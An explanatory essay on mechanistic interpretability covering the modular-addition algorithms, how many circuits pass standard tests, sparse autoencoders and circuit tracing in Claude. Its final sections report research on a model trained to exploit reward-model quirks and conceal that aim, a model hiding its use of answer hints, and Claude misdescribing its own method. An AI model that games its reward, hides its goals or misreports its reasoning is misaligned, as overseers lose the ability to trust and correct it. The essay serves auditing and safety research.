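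Even when researchers can observe every unit, it is not obvious which parts they should use to explain the network. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features. A feature is a pattern of activity, often spread over many units, that represents some property of the input. A circuit is a subset of the units and connections that does a particular job.

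### Adding on a clock face

The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round at 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it answered almost all the pairs it had never seen correctly.

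To find out how, the team analysed its weights and activity. The network represents each number as a point on a circle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

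sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The angle with this cosine and sine is 30°, or one o'clock. The network then gives every possible answer c a score, cos(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. With one circle, the neighbouring answers score almost as well. The network therefore uses several circles, on which each step turns by a different angle, and adds up the scores. A second circle with 150° per hour is enough to separate 1 from 2:

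| Candidate answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five circles, each with its own frequency (how many times a number goes round the circle as it increases from 0 to 113). A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 followed a simple formula with a single frequency. When the team replaced those units' activity with the formula, the network's loss (the error measure that training reduces) rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change.

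The team also tested the effect of removing parts of the scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. These results are stronger evidence than a good fit, because they show that the network's answers depend on the five frequencies and hardly on anything else.

Performance alone may not reveal that a network's mechanism is changing during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the loss barely changed on either the training pairs or the others, but the clock method was gradually replacing the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues could tell because deleting the five frequencies hurt performance on the training pairs more and more.

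### The pizza algorithm

Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that other networks add differently. They trained two transformers to add numbers that wrap round at 59. One had ordinary attention, the step that sets how much information a transformer takes from each input. In the other, the researchers fixed attention so that both numbers always counted equally. Both networks reached perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles, but only the first used the clock method.

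The second network uses the midpoint between the two numbers. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 0 and 1 lies 15° from the top. So does the midpoint of 10 and 3, although it is much closer to the centre. The midpoint of 5 and 8 lies on the same line, on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs that add up to 1 on the clock have their midpoints on this line, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to find which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint, hence the name "pizza".

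The clock method has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and attention can do this. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which units that replace negative values with zero can easily produce. The two methods also score answers differently (w is the angle per step):

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. It is 0.97 for 0 + 1 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. It is zero for 1 + 7 because the two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, so their factor is close to zero. The network compensates by using several circles.

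Three tests distinguish the two networks:

| Test | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of nudging the first and second number | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

In the first test, the researchers calculated how a small change to each number's representation would alter a score. Changing either number has the same effect if only the midpoint matters, but if the network multiplies the two, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs that are equally far apart, compared with how much it varies across all pairs. It is low for the pizza method, whose scores depend on the distance between the two numbers.

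In the third test, an intervention, the researchers deleted all but a few circles from the networks' representation of the numbers. When they left only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers at certain distances, as the formula predicts, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance.

For single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, but the clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained about 75%. That is a larger share than image networks explain in the responses of visual neurons. A researcher who had considered only the clock formula might have attributed the rest to noise.

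Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually. As it increased, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and some seemed to use both. Many used neither, and only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of deeper ones arranged the numbers in clear circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. Yamins and Nayebi's convergence theorems don't rule out this variety, since they apply to minimal networks of the same general kind.

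### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

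A unit that responds in a regular wave can supply this kind of clue. Suppose the numbers wrap round at 66 and a unit's response repeats every six numbers. The unit then responds the same way to 0, 6, 12 and so on, so its activity carries information about the remainder after division by 6. If the numbers wrap round at 67, which is prime, no such wave repeats exactly. The unit responds strongly to some answers and a little less to others, so it narrows down the possibilities without sorting them into exact groups. Units with other frequencies narrow them down differently, and together the units leave one answer. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

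Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number at which addition wraps round. Clock networks, pizza networks and ordinary layered networks all fitted this prediction closely. The team also replaced the first-layer units of many trained networks with simple waves, usually without losing accuracy. Later layers of deep transformers needed a more complicated formula. The team doesn't know why simple one-layer networks use every available frequency, while networks with another layer or trainable number representations use only a few.

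*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) uses geometry to reach a similar conclusion. Two positions on a circle define a point on a torus, and addition maps that point to a single position on a circle. On this account, the networks all approximate the same map from torus to circle but differ in their intermediate steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found trigonometric addition in image-generating networks trained to add numbers shown as pictures, so the method is not limited to transformers that receive numbers as symbols.

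These findings don't refute Zhong and colleagues. Computer scientists likewise treat two programs as the same search algorithm even if they store their data differently. The better description depends on the question. We need to know whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm to predict which sums it will get wrong when damaged, but the abstract description is enough to predict how many frequencies it will need for larger numbers. It is less surprising that many networks fit an abstract description, because it is easier to satisfy, but this one still excludes a memorised table of answers.

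### How many explanations pass the tests?

Researchers could tell clock from pizza because someone had thought of both. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations would pass the field's usual tests if they searched systematically. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively and trained them on simple logic. One task was XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it from simpler operations, including these two:

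(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues tested two common research strategies on a network with two hidden layers of three units each. The first strategy looks for a circuit that can do the task without the rest of the network, then interprets its units. They found 85 such circuits, all perfectly accurate. On average, each had 535.8 interpretations in which every unit acted as a logic gate and the gates fitted together.

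One unit can have two interpretations. For example, a unit's activity might be 0 when inputs A and B are both 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes "A or B" if we count any activity above 0.5 as "on", and "A and B" if we count only activity above 1.5. Either interpretation is allowed as long as the other units can be interpreted consistently with it.

In the second strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that behave like the algorithm's steps when they intervene on them. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network. Both passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to groups of units.

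Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

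The raw counts probably exaggerate the variety, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection. The test for circuits is also weak, because a circuit that can compute XOR by itself may not be the one the full network uses. But the second strategy uses interventions and still failed to single out one algorithm, so looking only at outputs doesn't fully explain the problem.

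Exhaustive search quickly becomes impossible as networks grow. The XOR network has 18 connections, which form 262,144 subsets. A version with five units in each hidden layer has 40 connections and more than a trillion subsets. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham on the computational hardness of such searches, which suggests that faster computers will not solve the problem. Hardness results usually concern the worst case, so some circuits may still be easy to find. In large models, researchers use shortcuts, such as testing components one at a time, so they can't know how many other circuits would have passed.

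### When the mapping does the computing

The intervention test in the second strategy comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the network. The test is meant to prevent researchers from giving plausible explanations that have nothing to do with the network's internal workings.

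Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two. We run it on 2, 3 and 4, and again on 1, 7 and 5. If we are right, some part of its activity represents 5 in the first run and 8 in the second. We copy that part from the second run into the first. The network should now output 8 + 4 = 12. The share of such swaps that produce the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

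The relevant activity is often spread over many units, so researchers apply a mapping that expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates. They swap one or more coordinates, then reverse the mapping. The mapping is usually linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, a complicated enough mapping can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activity in the hidden layers. The activity then identifies the input, and a flexible mapping can use it to calculate whatever the algorithm would have calculated at that stage. After the swap, the reverse mapping can choose activity that makes the network give the required answer, so the mapping performs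 the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

This also happened in practice. One of the team's tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With nonlinear mappings, untrained language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The team also found matches for very small trained models that couldn't do the task.

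Linear mappings avoid this result, but they could miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, and there is good evidence that networks encode some information this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in a mapping. Neuroscientists face the same choice when they map networks to brains, and Thobani and colleagues settled it by finding out which mappings relate one animal's brain to another's. Interpretability researchers could do something similar with copies of a network trained from different random starts.

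An untrained network is also a useful control, because a mapping that works equally well on random weights is not evidence about what training produced. Sutter and colleagues found that the mapping needed for a perfect match became simpler during training, so a mapping's complexity may be more informative than its accuracy.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues take seriously a pragmatic reply to these results, that several explanations can be acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. They note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If researchers want a single explanation, they doubt that choosing the simplest will be enough, since an explanation isn't wrong just because it needs one more unit. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring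 researchers to account for every part of the network that their explanation leaves out.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network has one true decomposition into parts. A biologist can study an organ, its cells or the molecules inside them, and none of these levels is the only real one. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This answers the dispute over modular addition well, because the explanations there are at different levels. It is less helpful for XOR, because Méloux and colleagues looked for conflicting explanations at the same level and for the same purpose.

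Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that each network has a single explanation, given by the structures it has learned. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by layer. The 85 XOR circuits passed only the behavioural test. But even if a unique explanation exists, the 159 matches found by intervention suggest that current tests can't always identify it.

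### What an explanation of a network has to meet

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation in mechanistic interpretability. It must concern the network itself, not the surrounding software. It must also refer to things that exist in the network, give the causal steps from input to output without gaps, and be falsifiable. They add that the field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. How precise an explanation should be depends on its use, since a safety guarantee needs more detail than a rough attempt to steer a model.

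Williams and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to behaviour as well. Unusual inputs and patterns of error can help distinguish algorithms, as the pizza network's trouble with nearly opposite numbers shows.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list more systematically the inferences that lie between an observation and a claim about mechanism. In their proposal, researchers should first ask how far a result depends on the method of measurement. They should also treat their choice of parts, such as single units or whole circuits, as a hypothesis to test. They should then find out whether the network uses the information they can decode from it, as Nanda and colleagues did when they deleted the five frequencies.

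A successful intervention shows that a part matters, but not what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing normally when experimenters briefly silence a brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing apparently disrupts other regions that can work without this one. Language models can also compensate when researchers remove an attention head, so the effect of removal can understate what the head normally does. To identify a part's role, researchers should state what operation they think it performs and predict which later activity will change and which will not.

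Researchers also need to find out how the parts of the system depend on one another. In mice preparing a movement, experimenters silenced one side of a motor area, and activity there quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover in time for the movement. The comparison showed that each side can sustain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

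The last step is to find out what stays the same in other networks and conditions, and to reconsider the choice of parts if necessary. Research on modular addition did this over about two years. The multiplication that Nanda and colleagues found occurs only in some networks, but the use of several frequencies to narrow down the answer is more general.

Hu and colleagues apply the same caution to networks trained on scientific data. A mechanism found inside such a network is a hypothesis about the world that researchers have to test with evidence from outside the network. For example, the most accurate of the orbit-predicting networks seemed to use Kepler's method instead of Newton's.

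## Does a simplified stand-in for a language model show how the model works?

Nanda and colleagues could describe most of the units in their addition network with a simple formula. Nobody can do this for a language model, because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore train a replacement model, a simpler network that reproduces the original's internal computations, and study that instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, developed a well-known version. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

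### From units to features

The likely reason why units respond to unrelated things is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many of them. For example, a layer with only two units can represent three concepts by giving each one its own combination of activities:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
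| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Both units respond to more than one concept, so neither has a clear meaning by itself. But as long as the concepts rarely occur together, the pattern of activity across both units shows which concept is present.

Researchers look for such combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a layer's activity x as a weighted sum of learned directions d:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

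Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the weights z, so most of the weights are zero for any one input. Each direction is a candidate feature, and there are usually far more features than units. A typical setting has 73,728 features for a layer with 2,304 dimensions. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activity contains, using few active features. A transcoder also uses few active features, but it predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input, so it can replace that part.

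### Tracing a circuit

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens (words or parts of words), and usually a block of ordinary units, which processes the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues replaced only the blocks of units, using a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features receives input at one layer and can contribute to the output of the blocks at that layer and every later one. The largest version for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

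When all the research model's blocks were replaced, its most likely next token still matched the original model's in 50% of the test cases. Ameisen and colleagues chose cases where the original predicted the correct token but gave it a probability below 80%, which left out the easiest ones. Errors in the early layers also grow as later layers build on them.

To study one prompt, the team makes the stand-in match the original model more closely. They copy the attention pattern from the original model's run on that prompt and hold it fixed. They also add a fixed error term to make up any difference between a block's original output and what the features supply. If a block's output is 10 and the features supply 8, the error term is 2.

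The corrected stand-in gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The error terms would guarantee this match whatever the features were, so it is no evidence of a shared mechanism. Suppose a change inside the model raises the block's output to 14 while the features supply only 9. With the fixed error term of 2, the stand-in gives 11 instead of 14.

Freezing attention also makes the stand-in easier to analyse, because the input to each feature becomes a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The contribution of feature s to feature t is:

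A = a_s × w

Here a_s is the activity of s, and w is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the features that influence the answer most. This typically cuts the number of features to a tenth, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

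In the last step, researchers test the graph on the original model. They change the activity that corresponds to a group of features, often by reversing its sign, and check whether later features and the answer change as predicted. Anthropic has made the tools public. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, presents replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

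### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When Haiku completes "36+59=", its graph contains parallel paths. On one path, features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for the last digits activate a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, which activates features for sums that end in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

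The features in the middle of each path work like entries in a table of sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network can't skip them. Suppose one feature had to respond whenever two digits add up to 5. Its input is an amount u that depends on the first digit plus an amount v that depends on the second, and it responds if the total is above a threshold. But these totals are linked:

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

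If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5.

Reversing the features for the final 6 suppressed the last-digit path but left the approximate path mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The first digit was still 9, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The experiments are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but the graph does not fully capture how the digits combine.

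The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the graph for its answer of 95 in that conversation contained the same features as before. A model's account of its method can therefore be wrong even when its answer is right. Claude probably learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add differently.

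The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, for example in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal publishes one volume a year and the first appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This makes it more likely that the feature corresponds to something the model uses.

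Other researchers have found evidence that language models add with a version of the clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues think their features largely describe the same computation divided up differently, and don't claim that their division is the most economical. Hu and colleagues argue more generally that sparse features are not a unique way to decompose a model's activity.

### The same output by another route

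The worm-fly model showed that training can produce the right output from the wrong parts. A replacement model faces a stricter test because it must reproduce the output of every block, not only the final answer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same program. He then shows that a transcoder can still go wrong within a single step.

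The original model in his example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two units per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned features that match the original model's units. Olah then made about 5% of the training examples identical, each with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. With this data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognised the repeated list and produced all three 1s at once, although the original model has no such unit. The penalty on active features favours this shortcut because memorising the list takes one active feature, while handling the three numbers separately takes three.

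The two mechanisms respond differently to a change in the input. Suppose, as a simplification, that the memorising feature has an activity of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 and adds this amount to each of the first three outputs. Given the input 1, 1, 1, it correctly outputs 1, 1, 1. If the first number drops to 0.5, it outputs 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, but the original outputs 0.5, 1, 1.

As a remedy, Olah proposes comparing such responses during training. A block's Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. When he penalised differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's, the memorising feature disappeared, though some related features remained slightly distorted. He calls the work very preliminary and expects complications in real models. A transcoder might learn to manipulate its Jacobian with features that are barely active. Superposition also adds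 interference to the original's Jacobian, and a good explanation should leave that interference out.

The cross-layer design creates a different problem because the transcoders can rewrite a circuit with several successive steps as a sum of single steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a small logical model with a known mechanism. If a model computes B from A and then C from B, for example, the stand-in might compute both B and C directly from A. Its output would be right, but the graph would be missing the step from B to C.

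Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case on a prompt where the model had to match Copenhagen with Denmark. A stand-in with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path through a series of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed this series into features in the first layer. The single-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, which the cross-layer graph left out. The cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read, but it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model works by this mutual reinforcement.

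Intervening on the original model is the main protection against such mistakes. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original. When the team disturbed the stand-in and the original in the same way, the activity of both had changed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The largest transcoders reproduced normal activity best but matched the original slightly less well when disturbed, so a better fit to normal activity again did not mean a better match to the mechanism.

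The tests of individual graphs are also easier to pass than they seem. With attention frozen, changing a feature is almost certain to have the predicted effect on the features it feeds directly, so only effects further along the path really test the graph. The team usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They acknowledge that this validation is very coarse and mostly use the graphs to generate hypotheses.

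Some computations are missing from the graphs. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention. The team later found three features that seem to respond to the correct option. Interventions showed that these features are crucial, but the graph did not show how they work. When the model refused a request to write malware that was disguised with scrambled spelling, the team could not trace why, because almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term.

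Another approach is to train a language model that is simple enough to study directly. In 2025 Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights were nonzero, then pruned them to find the circuit for each task. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's computations. A pruned circuit is itself a stand-in for the model, so it may do a task differently than the model does. Even in tiny logic networks, many different circuits can do the same task.

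### Interpretable features in untrained models

Circuit tracing depends on the features being meaningful. Researchers often check this by asking a language model to describe each feature, then testing whether the description predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether features pass this test only when the model they come from has learned something.

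Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features. It was then given passages with some words marked and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on the marked words. In the larger models, features from trained and random networks had similar scores.

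As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's representation with new random numbers every time it appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, so the test does not give everything a high score. The difference between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models.

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. Text has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are absent from any one passage, and a random network may preserve this structure. A random network might also make its input sparser. Their toy experiments gave some support to both.

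The features in random and trained networks still differed in a way that the scores didn't capture. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. They recommend that researchers routinely compare results with random networks and measure how abstract the features are.

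Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial activity they generated from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The best design recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, this design recovered 99.9%, while the other three still found almost none. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features, and the number it finds depends heavily on its design.

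Korznikov and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parameters random or close to their random starting values. These versions scored almost as well as fully trained ones on how well descriptions of features predicted their activity (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single features identified a concept (0.69 against 0.72). They did equally well on an intervention test (0.73 against 0.72), in which researchers replace some of the features active on "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

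These results mean that a high score on the usual tests is weak evidence of having found the model's own features. In the intervention test, a program also learns which of the tens of thousands of features to swap, so some of the score may come from that search rather than from the features. But the results don't show that random features are as good as learned ones. The closest scores came mostly from a version whose directions could turn by up to 37° from their random start, so it could still learn. When the team fixed the directions completely, the score on the intervention test fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

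Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They propose that new designs should clearly outperform the partly random versions. They did not test transcoders, so the results don't directly undermine circuit tracing. A similar control for circuit tracing would draw attribution graphs with partly random transcoders and measure how often those graphs pass the same intervention tests.

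### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can run a ground-truth test on a whole language model by training it to have a hidden property for investigators to find. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on documents about an invented study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have odd preferences, such as for recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit some of these preferences.

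The model also began to exploit preferences that it had encountered only in written descriptions, for example by ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. It had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The team also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its objective was:

| Teams | Access to the weights | Access to the training data | Found the objective? |
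|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes, all three |
| One | No, could only send prompts | No | No |

The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data. The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, which contained the documents about the invented study. The audit shows that investigators with good access can find a hidden objective, but it doesn't show how much studying the model's insides contributed.

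Anthropic researchers who already knew the objective also traced circuits in this model. They found a feature for the invented preferences and tested it on 100 short prompts. It was active on all 100 when they were formatted as conversations with an assistant, but on only one when the same text appeared without that format. The model therefore seemed to represent these preferences whenever it was acting as an assistant, whatever the topic.

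After a poem, suppressing this and related features reduced the chance that the model would begin an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In another test, the model had listed law schools and was about to add irrelevant advice. Suppressing the features reduced the share of continuations that told the user to call emergency services from 42% to 6%, and the share that encouraged voting from 56% to zero.

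When the model suggested chocolate as a soup ingredient, by contrast, most of the influence came from general cooking features and only a little from the features for the invented preferences. The preference features still affected the answer, since suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". Training had directly rewarded suggesting chocolate, so the model seems to have learned a shortcut as well as the general aim. An observer who saw only the answers could not easily have told the two apart.

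A stand-in may also help detect that a model has changed. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a small language model to use hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions without mentioning them in its written reasoning. The altered model answered 98% of the questions correctly with hints and 38% without. They then looked for anomalies by applying transcoders trained on the original model to the altered one. An investigator could use an anomaly to decide where to look, but would still need to intervene on the altered model to identify the new mechanism.

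Researchers could measure what replacement models add to an audit by giving some teams circuit-tracing tools without the training data, and others only the ability to send prompts. They could also include models with no hidden objective to find out how often a convincing graph leads investigators to report a hidden objective that isn't there.
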